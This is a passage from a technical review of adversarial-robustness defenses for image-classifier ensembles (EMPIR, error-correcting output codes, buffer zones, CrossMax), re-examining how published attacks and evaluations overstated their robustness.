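This was a surrogate attack, and formally it optimized the wrong quantity. Like the mean score in the three-member example, the average counts all three members, although two votes decide the outcome. With two classes, true-class probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.99 produce a wrong vote, while 0.55, 0.55 and 0.01 produce a right one. The second set is still better by the attack's objective because its average is lower.

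The mismatch disappears if the attack can push the loss high enough. With two classes, a correct vote requires at least two of the three members to give the true class a probability of 0.5 or more. The average is then at least 1/3, so any image that brings it below 1/3 fools the vote. With ten classes, an average below 1/15 means that at most one member still votes for the true class. Lowering the average this far is harder than fooling two members, but not much harder if one change can fool all three. The 1.5% result suggests that this was usually possible.

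Averaging probabilities may also have helped to direct the attack. With two classes and the usual logistic function, the slope of a member's probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of its score. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99 or 0.01. If the scores have similar slopes, averaging probabilities, unlike averaging raw scores, makes the attack depend mostly on members close to their boundaries and little on those that are very confident or already fooled.

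Tramèr and colleagues left readers to find out whether a consistent loss would bring the accuracy to 0% and whether the three members are equally robust. Better surrogates for votes exist, including those of Devvrit and colleagues. The re-evaluation changed both the loss and the number of steps, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

### Masking from rounding alone

Bernhard and colleagues tested quantised networks one at a time, so any masking they found came from the rounding, not a vote. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks with both weights and activations quantised. The first three attacks use gradients, and the last two only query the model's scores.

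| Attack | Full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 79% | 87% | 88% |
| One gradient step | 12% | 66% | 19% | 18% |
| Basic iterative method | 7% | 66% | 6% | 6% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 3% | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| SPSA | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| ZOO | 0% | 56% | 83% | 73% |

The 1-bit network clearly masks its gradient, because SPSA left 16% accuracy where the iterative gradient attack left 66%. The 2-bit and 4-bit networks look slightly more robust than the full-precision one under a single gradient step but not under the iterative attack, which weakens the one-step evidence behind EMPIR. Sen and colleagues also found low-precision networks more robust under Carlini and Wagner's attack, but in Bernhard and colleagues' tests of that attack, the 2-bit and 4-bit networks had an advantage of only two or three points.

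ZOO failed on most images for a different reason. It makes tiny changes to single pixel values, which usually leave every rounded activation the same but occasionally make an activation jump to another value. The estimated slope is therefore either zero or very large. SPSA changes all pixel values together and was much less affected. When Bernhard and colleagues quantised only the weights, ZOO succeeded on every image, so the masking came from rounding the activations.

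Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, also found vanishing gradients in quantised networks. They rescaled the networks' scores by a temperature, which does not move the decision boundary, and their attacks then succeeded almost every time. The apparent robustness therefore could not have come from a more distant boundary.

For EMPIR, these results suggest that 2-bit activations did little to stop an iterative attack with an approximate backward pass. The effect of the vote is harder to isolate. On handwritten digits, Sen and colleagues measured 14.32% accuracy for one full-precision network under the one-step attack, 31% for an ensemble of three, and 56.9% for three low-precision networks. Combining networks and lowering their precision both raised accuracy, but a one-step attack alone can't show how much of either gain came from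 gradient masking. Attacking each member alone, then the average, then the vote, with equally strong attacks, would settle the question, but nobody has published that experiment.

Neither Sen and colleagues nor Tramèr and colleagues report a query attack on EMPIR. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* had two score-based attacks, NES and Square Attack, among its options, but the 24 defended models it tested did not include EMPIR. The closest evidence is that SPSA succeeded against single quantised networks. This shows that such networks have adversarial examples within the usual budget, but not that the same change can fool two of them at once. HopSkipJump would be a natural test because it needs no gradient from the rounding or the vote.

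### Whether different precisions fail together

Bernhard and colleagues also built an ensemble from five networks, one with full precision and the others with 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble answered only if at least four networks agreed, which happened for 87% of unaltered images. They had found that adversarial examples often failed to transfer between networks of different precision, and that the networks' gradients at the original image were nearly perpendicular.

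Bernhard and colleagues nevertheless fooled the ensemble with 59% of the adversarial examples they made using SPSA against the full-precision network alone. In each case, at least four of the five networks must have agreed on the same wrong class, though the attack had targeted only one. An attacker needs to fool only two of EMPIR's three networks, and can target all three.

The defense did better in other tests. Only 18% of the SPSA examples made against the 1-bit network got a wrong answer. On photographs of house numbers, where all five networks had to agree, 20% of the examples made against the full-precision network got a wrong answer. Bernhard and colleagues accept that the defense is useless against an attacker who knows how the target device implements the model.

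Random starting weights, EMPIR's other source of diversity, don't seem to help much. Ravikumar and colleagues trained copies of the same network from different starting weights and measured how often PGD examples made on one copy fooled another. For one common CIFAR-10 design, the rate was 90% or 98%, depending on the training algorithm. For another, it was 59% or 52%, so the choice of network matters too. They found that using different architectures and rounding the input image did more to prevent transfer.

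*Improving the Robustness of Quantized Deep Neural Networks to White-Box Attacks* (2023), a later paper on quantised ensembles, combines random rounding with an information-theoretic way of training the ensemble. An evaluator would have to approximate the rounding and average over the random draws.

### Ensembles of weak defenses

Three years before EMPIR, He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, had asked whether several weak defenses could make a strong one. They measured how far an attacker had to change an image, which says more about the boundary than accuracy at a single budget does. They attacked three combinations:

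- Feature squeezing runs a classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy. It flags the image if the outputs differ too much.
- Specialists+1 combines a network that knows all the classes with specialists that each know some of them. It takes a majority vote if the relevant networks disagree, and treats a low level of agreement as a sign of attack.
- The last combination joins three separately designed detectors and rejects an image if any of them objects.

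The attacks succeeded on every image in all three cases, though each test used at most 100 images. The table gives average straight-line distances:

| Combination | Images | No defense | Strongest part alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1 | Digits | 1.38 | Not given | 2.50 |
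| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | Not given | 0.18 |

Feature squeezing posed almost the same problem as EMPIR, because reducing the colour levels is a form of rounding. He et al. followed the gradient of only the two unrounded copies, but included the rounded copy when checking whether an altered image had succeeded. They relied on the search finding images that also worked after rounding, and it did.

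On CIFAR-10, fooling the whole combination took a smaller change to the image than fooling colour reduction alone. An image that fools the combination should normally fool each of its parts, so the 0.945 for colour reduction alone is probably an overestimate caused by a weak search.

He and colleagues conclude that combining weak defenses does not significantly improve robustness, but the distances did increase, sometimes by more than a trivial amount. They call the distance of 4.76 for digits very small, but it is equivalent to turning about 23 of an image's 784 pixels from black to white. The 81% increase for specialists+1 probably overstates the defense's benefit. The attack had to make every relevant network output the same randomly chosen wrong class, while the attack on the undefended network seems to have been allowed any wrong class. When the chosen class was one often confused with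 the original, the average distance was 1.86, only 35% above the undefended figure.

He and colleagues suggest that the results were weak partly because adversarial examples transfer between detectors. Examples made against either of two detectors fooled a third at least 92% of the time, but examples made against the third fooled the other two only about a fifth of the time. Shared weaknesses can therefore explain only part of the result.

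Sen and colleagues cite this study among those suggesting that ensembles may improve robustness, although it found little benefit. After breaking EMPIR, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ensembles of weak defenses still appear weak. Neither result rules out that much larger collections could work. *ATHENA* (2020) accepts that two or three weak defenses are unlikely to stop every attack, so it combines many networks, each trained on images altered in a different way.

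## Ensembles that decode an error-correcting code

EMPIR's three networks all learn the same ten-class task, so one change to an image is likely to fool several of them. Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, gave the members different tasks instead. They assign each class a code word of N bits and train networks to output the right bits for each image. Each bit indicates which of two groups the image's class belongs to, and each bit position groups the classes differently. The ensemble returns the class whose code word is closest to the bits the networks output. Communication systems use the same method to recover a message after noise has flipped some of its bits.

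### How many wrong bits a code tolerates

The Hamming distance between two code words is the number of bits in which they differ. Here is a six-bit code for four classes:

| Class | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 | Bit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Any two of these words differ in four bits. Suppose the image shows a cat and only bit 2 is wrong. The output 010000 is at distance 1 from cat, 3 from car and truck, and 5 from dog, so the ensemble still predicts cat. If bits 1 and 2 are both wrong, the output 110000 is at distance 2 from cat, car and truck, and the prediction depends on the tie-breaking rule. If bit 3 is wrong as well, the nearest word is car. In general, a code whose closest words are d bits apart corrects up to (d − 1)/2 wrong bits, rounded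 down, which is one bit here.

A majority vote between two classes is the same rule with code words such as 000 and 111, and it tolerates errors in almost half of its members. Codes for many classes tolerate a smaller share. Plotkin's bound limits the minimum distance d of an N-bit code for M classes to (N/2) · M/(M − 1), so no code for ten classes is guaranteed to correct errors in 28% of its bits. Verma and Swami's 16-bit code has the largest possible distance, 8, and corrects up to three wrong bits.

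This count protects the ensemble only if a single change to the image does not flip many bits together. In the six-bit code, bits 1 and 2 both encode whether the image shows a vehicle. A change that makes a cat look like a vehicle will probably flip both, which is more than the code can correct. Song, Kang and Tay (2021), in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, give an example in which two bits are exact opposites for every class. Those two bits also encode the same distinction, so a change that fools one network fools the other.

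Four classes allow only seven different questions, but ten allow 511, so a designer can easily avoid repetition. Even so, one change to the image can flip the answers to several different questions. Suppose every bit has the same score and the same steepness, so an attacker has to move the image a distance a to flip any one bit. The 16-bit code gives a wrong answer only when at least four bits are wrong. If the gradients of those four bits point the same way, moving by a flips them all and the code adds no protection. If they are perpendicular, the attacker has to move by a in each of four directions, a total distance of √4 · a = 2a.

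Verma and Swami argue that when code words are far apart, changing the predicted class requires a larger change to the image, provided that the outputs are about as sensitive to the image as an ordinary network's. They report that this held on several datasets. But when bits respond to the same changes, a single change can move many of them at once, which can cancel the gain. To make the errors less correlated, they split the code evenly among four separate networks.

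### The decoder and the claims

The decoder does not count wrong bits. It passes each raw score z through tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. With the code's bits written as −1 and +1, it computes a correlation for each class k and turns the correlations into probabilities:

sₖ = Σ Cₖᵢ · tanh(zᵢ)

pₖ = max(sₖ, 0) / Σⱼ max(sⱼ, 0)

If every output is −1 or +1, sₖ equals N minus twice the Hamming distance, so the nearest code word has the highest correlation. Otherwise, a few wrong outputs of large magnitude can outweigh a larger number of correct outputs of small magnitude. For two classes that differ in eight bits, three wrong bits at full magnitude contribute −3 and five correct bits at 0.5 contribute 2.5, so the wrong class scores higher even though the code should correct three errors. Outputs between −1 and +1 also let the score vary smoothly with the image, which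 gives an attack a gradient to follow.

On CIFAR-10, Verma and Swami reported these accuracies, with PGD at a budget of 0.031:

| Model | Unaltered images | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.4% | 7.0% |
| Adversarially trained network | 87.1% | 47.0% |
| 16-bit code, one network | 86.6% | 9.9% |
| 16-bit code, four networks | 88.8% | 51.5% |
| 32-bit code, four networks | 89.1% | 57.4% |
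| 64-bit code, four networks | 89.6% | 60.1% |

The defense appeared to beat adversarial training without training on any attack. NeurIPS accepted the paper, and its published review summary called the results very promising (NeurIPS, 2019).

On handwritten digits, the ensemble kept nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is too high to be correct. An attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same uniform mid-grey. The ensemble must then give every image the same label, which is right for only about one digit in ten. So the attack had missed adversarial examples for more than a quarter of the images. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has no fixed budget, failed on every digit tested against the 16-bit ensemble, which is another common warning sign.

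Verma and Swami used the grey image to explain why accuracy fell sharply around 0.5. They took the curve's later drop to near zero as "crucial evidence" that the defense did not rely on gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same curve. The accuracy at 0.5 shows that the gradient was failing on many images, and the drop to near zero at enormous budgets shows only that it was not completely useless.

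### How the arithmetic broke the gradient

Tramèr and colleagues found a likely cause in the code. After the S-shaped function, the program took a logarithm, applied softmax (which is normally used to turn scores into probabilities), and took another logarithm to compute the cross-entropy loss. The first logarithm and the softmax cancel out mathematically, because softmax exponentiates its inputs and rescales them to add up to one, but each step can lose information when a computer carries it out.

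The slope of tanh shows how this happens:

| Raw score z | tanh(z) | Slope, 1 − tanh²(z) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.9951 | 0.0099 |
| 5 | 0.99991 | 0.00018 |
| 10 | Rounds to 1 | Rounds to 0 |

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, tanh(z) rounds to exactly 1 once z exceeds about 9, and the computed slope is then zero. The true slope at z = 10 is about 8 × 10⁻⁹. A bit with z this large therefore contributes nothing to the attack's gradient.

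The logarithms cause the opposite problem, a slope that can become infinite. Verma and Swami used Hadamard codes, whose words have zero correlation with each other, so if the outputs match one word exactly, every other class gets a probability of zero. The logarithm's slope is infinite at zero, and the gradient can then become zero times infinity, which is undefined. Adding a small constant before the logarithm would prevent the undefined result but would not restore the lost slope. Even when nothing reaches zero exactly, the gradient is a product of very large and very small numbers, and rounding can make it inaccurate.

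Networks built only from standard components can still have obfuscated gradients, because chaining those components can make the calculation unstable. Verma and Swami had argued that obfuscated gradients were unlikely to be the main source of robustness because their networks used only such components. Unlike a hard vote, this decoder was already smooth, so the attacker only needed to avoid the unstable steps.

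### The re-evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues removed the S-shaped function and the first logarithm, so each class's score became a weighted sum of raw outputs, Σ Cₖᵢ · zᵢ. They also replaced cross-entropy with a margin loss. These changes reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 20% at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

They then attacked towards each of the nine wrong classes, with five random starts for each, and kept any adversarial example that appeared during a run. At 100 steps per run, this allowed up to 4,500 gradient steps per image. Accuracy fell below 5%, compared with the 57% originally reported.

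Removing tanh changes the function under attack, because one very confident bit can now outweigh several others. Suppose two classes differ in four bits, with raw scores of −1, −1, −1 and 10 in favour of the true class. The raw scores sum to 7, which favours the true class, but after tanh they sum to about −1.3, so the real ensemble answers wrongly. The attacker therefore has to check success on the real ensemble, as with the averaged surrogate for a vote.

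*Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (Zhang, Tondi and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack with a harder goal, which is to force a randomly chosen wrong class. The ensemble had a separate branch for each bit, but all branches shared their first six layers. The attack uses the raw outputs and concentrates on whichever bit agrees least with the target's code word, while keeping the change to the image small. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded for 98.6% of 300 images. On traffic signs, with a 32-bit code, it succeeded for 93.3%, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack, applied to the correlations after tanh, succeeded for only 42.3% with the same settings. Testing with only Carlini and Wagner's attack would therefore have considerably overestimated the defense's robustness.

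The code may still have moved the decision boundary slightly farther from the images. On CIFAR-10, the typical change per pixel value was about 3.1 levels out of 255, compared with 2.6 for an ordinary network under Carlini and Wagner's attack (converted from the decibel figures that Zhang and colleagues give). On traffic signs, the changes were about 50% larger than for the ordinary network. These comparisons are rough because the attacks and their success rates differed. Zhang and colleagues call the gain in security minor.

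They also tested the claim that the ensemble gives adversarial examples low probabilities. They pushed the attack further past the boundary, which raised the average probability of the wrong class to 0.993, above the 0.908 that unaltered images received for their true class. The change to the images grew to about 4.3 levels per pixel value. A low-confidence alarm would therefore catch only attacks that stop as soon as the label changes.

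### Sharing layers or training separately

Song and colleagues used 30 bits and chose a code whose words differed from one another as much as possible, as did its questions. All 30 classifiers shared most of their layers, and a term in the training loss encouraged diversity. The evaluation followed two of Tramèr and colleagues' recommendations by omitting the unstable logarithm and using a margin loss. Song and colleagues report 71.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at a budget of 0.04, without adversarial training.

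Their own results suggest that the attack was too weak. It left Verma and Swami's 16-bit ensemble with 63.1% accuracy, although Verma and Swami had measured 51.5% for that design at a smaller budget, even with the faulty gradient. In another experiment, Song and colleagues' ensemble had only 59.6% accuracy at a budget of 0.03. If this was the same trained model, its accuracy at 0.04 cannot be higher, so 71.6% is at least 12 points too high. Adding adversarial training gave 69.4% at 0.03, but that figure depends on the same kind of attack.

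Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, suspected that shared layers were the main weakness. They compared ensembles in which four bits, two bits or one bit depended on the same early layers. They ran several versions of PGD on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images at 0.031, varying the loss and removing tanh in some of them. The table gives the accuracy under the most damaging version:

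| Code length | Errors the code can correct | Four bits share layers | Two bits share layers | Fully separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 3 | 1.4% | 7.1% | 26.4% |
| 32 bits | 7 | 3.3% | 11.7% | 25.0% |
| 64 bits | 15 | 5.6% | 12.0% | 23.6% |

Separate networks helped far more than longer codes. The 64-bit code corrects five times as many errors as the 16-bit code but was no harder to fool when the networks were separate. Philippon and Gagné think this is because the longer codes contained more questions that resembled each other.

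They also counted the wrong bits in attacked images. In ensembles with shared layers, the most common count was the full distance between code words, which is 8 for the 16-bit code. The attack had usually moved the output to another class's code word, as one would expect if the bits fail together. With separate networks, the counts were more spread out and closer to 4, the smallest number of wrong bits that can cause a mistake.

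Song and colleagues had found the opposite: accuracy under attack fell from 71.6% to 51.1% when their classifiers stopped sharing layers. They blamed overfitting, and the version without shared layers was also less accurate on unaltered images. But their attack seems to have been weak, so sharing layers may have made the ensemble harder to attack using gradients without making it more robust.

The 26.4% is probably too high as well. Just keeping successful examples from earlier steps had reduced PGD's figure from 41.1% to 26.4%, and Philippon and Gagné did not add the nine target classes and five restarts that had helped lower the original defense's accuracy from under 20% to under 5%. They argue that masking had little effect, since accuracy fell to about zero at a budget of 0.08. This is better evidence than Verma and Swami's curve because 0.08 is far too small to erase an image, but the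 attacks could still have missed examples at 0.031. Still, the same set of attacks reduced the accuracy of an average of sixteen ordinary networks to 0%, so using separate networks with different tasks probably added some real robustness.

That comparison also shows why removing an unstable step is not always enough. For the average of sixteen ordinary networks, PGD with cross-entropy left 0.4% accuracy. When Philippon and Gagné removed each network's softmax and summed the raw scores, the same attack left 61.3%. Summing sixteen sets of scores probably makes the gaps between classes so large that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. When PGD used a margin loss instead, accuracy fell to 0%.

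Adversarial training raised the 16-bit ensemble's accuracy under attack to 41.6% when each network trained on examples made against that network alone, and to 44.2% when those examples came from a stronger attack. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.8% to 80.7% in the first case and 75.2% in the second. Training on examples made against the whole ensemble reached at most 36.4% under attack. An attack on the ensemble needs to fool only some of its networks, so the others learn little from its examples. The best result is slightly below the 47.0% that Verma and Swami measured for a single adversarially trained network, though that network was much larger than any in the ensemble.

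*Contrastive ECOC* (Chou and Chen, 2025) learns the code from the data instead of fixing it in advance. The best of its three versions kept 14.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ordinary PGD, and the other two kept 3.2% or less. Chou and Chen did not try an attack adapted to the decoder, and one could lower these figures further.

### The missing query attacks

None of these evaluations queried the ensemble. Song and colleagues came closest by testing 392 altered traffic signs computed on another network. Their ensemble classified 79.6% of the signs correctly, compared with 48.2% for an ordinary network. *Beware the Black-Box* included the original defense in its black-box tests. A score-based attack such as Square Attack would have been an easy way to check the 57% figure, because the decoder's probabilities change before the label does.

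Query attacks matter more when the decoder counts bits. Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023), in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, round each network's output to 0 or 1, correct a limited number of errors, and refuse to answer if no code word is close enough. Rounding flattens the gradient, as a hard vote does, so they ran the Boundary Attack alongside PGD to check that any robustness was not due to gradient masking.

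Their design also has to balance correcting errors against rejecting bad inputs. With a 16-bit code for ten classes, random bits exactly match a code word about 0.015% of the time. If the ensemble corrects up to three errors, it accepts random bits 10.6% of the time. Fentham and colleagues therefore advise correcting no more errors than the task requires.

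## Ensembles that answer only when enough members agree

An ensemble that decodes code words can refuse an input whose bits match no class well. Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) use a simpler rule in *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification*. Several networks classify the image, and the ensemble returns a class only if at least κ of them agree. Otherwise it returns a null label to mark the image as suspicious. In their experiments, all the networks had to agree. They use the term "buffer zones" for the regions between classes where the networks disagree. To get a cat classified as a dog, an attacker has to push the image across the whole buffer zone, until every network classifies it as a dog.

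### Secret transformations and the loss of clean accuracy

Agreement adds little if the same change fools every network, so each network receives a differently altered copy of the image. To make each copy, the ensemble computes Ax + b, where x is the image, A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed pattern, and then resizes the result. With eight networks, the sizes range from the original 32 pixels per side to 104. Each network trains on its own version of the images. The attacker may know the method, but the defender keeps the matrices, patterns and weights secret.

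Mahmood and colleagues argue that the attacker's change therefore reaches each network in a different form. On CIFAR-10, only the resizing has this effect. Randomizing A lowered accuracy too much there, so they left A out and used only b, a random offset on 35% of the pixels. Adding a fixed pattern to an image doesn't alter the attacker's change to it. The patterns may still help, because networks trained on different patterns can have different weaknesses.

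Requiring unanimity lowers accuracy on ordinary images. An undefended network classified 92.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 85.1% for two networks that had to agree, 81.1% for four and 75.7% for eight. Most of the loss must come from refusals. A single transformed network was right about 91% of the time, and a unanimous ensemble can be wrong only where every member is wrong. If even one of the eight networks was that accurate, the ensemble gave wrong answers to at most 9% of images and refused at least 15%.

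### Why the claims cover only black-box attackers

PGD would fail on a unanimous vote, as it does on any count of hard votes, but *Besting the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) doesn't treat such a failure as evidence of robustness. It argues that a defense can resist white-box attacks without resisting black-box attacks, because a masked gradient can stop the first kind without affecting the second. The paper adds that anyone with the weights can also run every query attack, so only the white-box attacks that rely solely on the gradient are weak.

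They left out white-box attacks partly for practical reasons. They consider a defense against white-box attackers extremely hard to design, and online services usually keep their weights secret. They also wanted to compare many defenses under identical attacks, and a strong white-box attack often has to be tailored to one defense. But the argument about masking is a reason to run both kinds of attack, and they report no attack that uses their own ensemble's weights. An evaluator could build such an attack without much trouble, because gradients pass through both the resizing and the added pattern, and only the vote needs a differentiable substitute.

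### Nine defenses tested with substitute networks

*Beware the Black-Box*, a study by some of the same researchers, tested nine published defenses on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.05 on CIFAR-10, more than the usual 0.031, and by up to 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST.

None of the attacks searched for adversarial examples by querying the target. Each one trained a substitute network, attacked it with one of six gradient methods, and tried the resulting images on the target. The study used two versions:

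- The pure attack trains the substitute on the original images and labels. It sends the target nothing until the final test.
- The adaptive attack trains the substitute on the labels that the target returns, as Papernot and colleagues did. The study gave this attacker between 1% and 100% of the training images.

The study measures how much more accurate each defense is than an undefended network on attacked images. On each dataset, seven of the nine defenses gained less than 25 percentage points. Three of the nine combine several models, and the table lists their results under the adaptive attack. The figures for buffer zones are for an attacker who has all the training images.

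| Defense | How it combines its members | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained to give diverse predictions | Average | Slightly worse than no defense | About the same as no defense |
| Error-correcting codes | Nearest code word | Worse than no defense, except against the attacker with 1% of the data | 6.8 points better on average |
| Buffer zones, eight networks | Unanimity or refusal | 66.7 points better | 80.9 points better |

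Of the three defenses, only buffer zones could refuse to answer, and a refusal counts as a failed attack in their figures. The 66.7-point gain and the 17.13-point loss in clean accuracy both match the results in *Besting the Black-Box*, where an attack succeeds only if the output is a wrong class. The two papers apparently measured the same networks, so neither independently confirms the other.

Refusals also weaken the adaptive attack. The substitute has no null class, so the attacker has to drop every image that the target refuses. On Fashion-MNIST, the adaptive attack did better than the pure one against almost every defense, but not against the eight-network buffer zones. *Beware the Black-Box* suggests that the missing training data is the reason. If so, part of the defense's measured gain comes from a badly trained substitute and does not indicate how close the adversarial examples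 are.

The study left out direct query attacks on the grounds that they perform poorly on randomised models and even a little noise can deter them. But none of the three defenses in the table uses randomness when it classifies an image. The 2019 paper had left out decision-based attacks because they need so many queries. Mahmood and colleagues did concede in their appendix that an attacker with unlimited access who could scan the boundaries would achieve the best possible success rate.

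### What direct queries found

In *Besting the Black-Box*, which renames the method barrier zones, Mahmood and colleagues did run such attacks. They used HopSkipJump and RayS, which see only the returned class or the refusal, and allowed RayS 10,000 queries per image. They summarise each result in one score:

δ = p − p_d · (1 − α)

Here p is the undefended network's clean accuracy, p_d is the defended model's, and α is the share of correctly classified images for which the attack obtains a wrong class. The table shows 1 − α, calculated from the CIFAR-10 scores, which is the share of those images on which the strongest attack of each kind failed. Refusals count as failed attacks.

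| Defense | Clean accuracy | Substitute, no queries | Substitute trained on queries | Direct label queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 44% | 26% | 0% |
| One network that refuses below 99% confidence | 79% | 86% | 89% | 0% |
| Two unanimous networks | 85% | 76% | 75% | 0% |
| Four unanimous networks | 81% | 88% | 88% | 16% |
| Eight unanimous networks | 76% | 93% | 93% | 39% |
| Six of the eight, chosen at random for each query | 78% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
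| Adversarially trained network | 75% | 55% | 77% | 52% |

The eight unanimous networks look close to secure against substitute attacks, but direct queries found wrong answers within the budget for 61% of images. The single network with a confidence threshold resisted substitutes about as well as four unanimous networks did, yet the direct attacks fooled it every time. A failed substitute attack shows only that examples made on another network did not carry over. A direct attack tests the ensemble's own boundary, so its successes prove that wrong answers lie within the budget.

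Much of the resistance to substitute models also seems to come from the ability to refuse an answer rather than from the secret transformations. A pair of networks with different designs and no transformations withstood attacks made with the query-trained substitute on 63% of images, compared with 75% for the transformed pair and 26% for the undefended network. Both pairs had a clean accuracy of about 85%.

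Requiring agreement probably moved the wrong answers further from the original images. The two-network and four-network ensembles use subsets of the eight networks, and an image that fools all eight must also fool any four of them, so adding a network to a unanimous ensemble can't bring a wrong answer closer. The direct attacks failed 0% of the time against two networks, 16% against four and 39% against eight. On Fashion-MNIST, the rates were about 10%, 53% and 89%. These attacks don't use gradients, so a flat gradient can't explain the trend. Some of it may come from the limit on queries, because an ensemble that refuses more often leaves the attacker a smaller target region to find.

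The results on CIFAR-10 are worse than those from adversarial training. At a similar clean accuracy, the adversarially trained network withstood direct queries on 52% of images and refused none.

### Choosing the networks at random

Mahmood and colleagues claim more than 85% robust accuracy against every kind of black-box attack they tested. On CIFAR-10, this claim depends on the version that picks six of the eight networks at random for each query and requires all six to agree. They attribute its success against direct queries to this random selection, which disturbs the estimates that attacks such as HopSkipJump rely on.

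But if the random version uses the same eight trained networks, as the description implies, its 87% must be far too high. An image that all eight networks put in the same wrong class also gets that class from any six of them, so it would fool the random version every time. The attacks found such an image for 61% of the images that the fixed ensemble had classified correctly. The two versions start from slightly different sets of correctly classified images, but even allowing for that, the random version's true figure can't be much above 41%.

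An attacker could find these images without access to the fixed ensemble. There are 28 ways to choose six networks from eight. If all eight agree on a class, every query returns it. If only seven agree, the network that disagrees is left out in 7 of the 28 choices, so a query returns the class a quarter of the time, and five queries in a row return it about once in a thousand tries. The attacker can therefore reproduce the fixed ensemble's answers almost perfectly by sending each image up to five times and treating any refusal as final, then run HopSkipJump on those answers. This takes at most five times as many queries.

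Other kinds of randomness may be harder to remove. *Closing the Gap* reports that adding random noise can raise robust accuracy even against PopSkipJump, a variant of HopSkipJump made for models whose answers vary, though it lowers clean accuracy. Choosing at random among eight fixed networks is much easier to remove, because repeating a query a few times is enough to expose any disagreement.

### When the attacker wants a refusal

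In all of these results, a refusal counts as a success for the defense. But an attacker might want to stop the ensemble from answering, and fooling one network is enough to do that. In the three-member example, the attacker could force a refusal at distance 1.0 but needed distance 3.162 to force a wrong answer. Adding a network can reduce the distance needed to force a refusal but can never increase it.

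The published figures suggest this would be easy on CIFAR-10, where the direct attacks fooled a single transformed network on every image tested. A change that fools one member of the unanimous ensemble leads either to a refusal or, if the others make the same mistake, to a wrong answer. An attacker who accepts either outcome could therefore probably prevent a correct answer on nearly every image at the same budget, which would bring the ensemble's robust accuracy in the usual sense close to zero.

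Mahmood and colleagues mention attackers who try to overwhelm a system with images that it marks as suspicious, and leave that problem to future work. A lower threshold would be one way to limit it. If only six of the eight networks had to agree, an attacker would have to fool three networks instead of one to force a refusal. Clean accuracy would also rise, since one or two dissenting networks could no longer block a correct answer. The experiments with fixed ensembles used only unanimity, so they don't show how much protection against wrong answers a lower threshold would lose.

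## CrossMax: a median-like rule that passed a standard test and then failed

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built an ensemble from the inner layers of a single network and combined the layers' predictions with CrossMax, a rule that works much like a median. Without adversarial training, their best models reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a harder set of small photographs in 100 classes. Both figures came from AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8/255. A later re-evaluation with attacks adapted to the defense found robust accuracy of 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and 13.8% on CIFAR-100.

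### Noisy copies and inner layers

The defense first makes four copies of each 32 × 32 image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts the copy by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour. It then enlarges the copies to full size and stacks them, so the network receives twelve colour channels instead of three. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the small involuntary movements of the human eye, which give the brain many slightly different views of the same object. In their training runs, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 per pixel value, more than six times the attacker's budget.

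They fine-tuned a 152-layer network on these stacks and attached a simple linear classifier to each inner layer. They used inner layers because of an experiment on a network of the same design. When they attacked its final output, only the last few layers misclassified the image, while the earlier ones still mostly classified it correctly. Attacks on early or middle layers also mainly fooled layers in the same part of the network.

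Each of those attacks targeted a single layer. The experiment therefore shows that a change made for one layer seldom fools distant layers, but not that a change made for all of them would have to be large.

### How CrossMax combines scores

To keep one member's very large scores from deciding the outcome, Fort and Lakshminarayanan looked to Vickrey auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so that a single extravagant bid can't set the price. CrossMax has three steps:

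1. From each predictor's scores, subtract that predictor's highest score.
2. From the results for each class, subtract the highest result that any predictor gave to that class.
3. For each class, take the median over the predictors. For inner layers, which differ in quality, take the third-highest value or a similar rank instead.

Suppose three predictors score three classes as follows:

| | Raw scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
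|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | (5, 2, 0) | (0, −3, −5) | (0, −3, −2) |
| Predictor 2 | (4, 3, 1) | (0, −1, −3) | (0, −1, 0) |
| Predictor 3 | (1, 20, 0) | (−19, 0, −20) | (−19, 0, −17) |
| Median | | | (0, −1, −2) |

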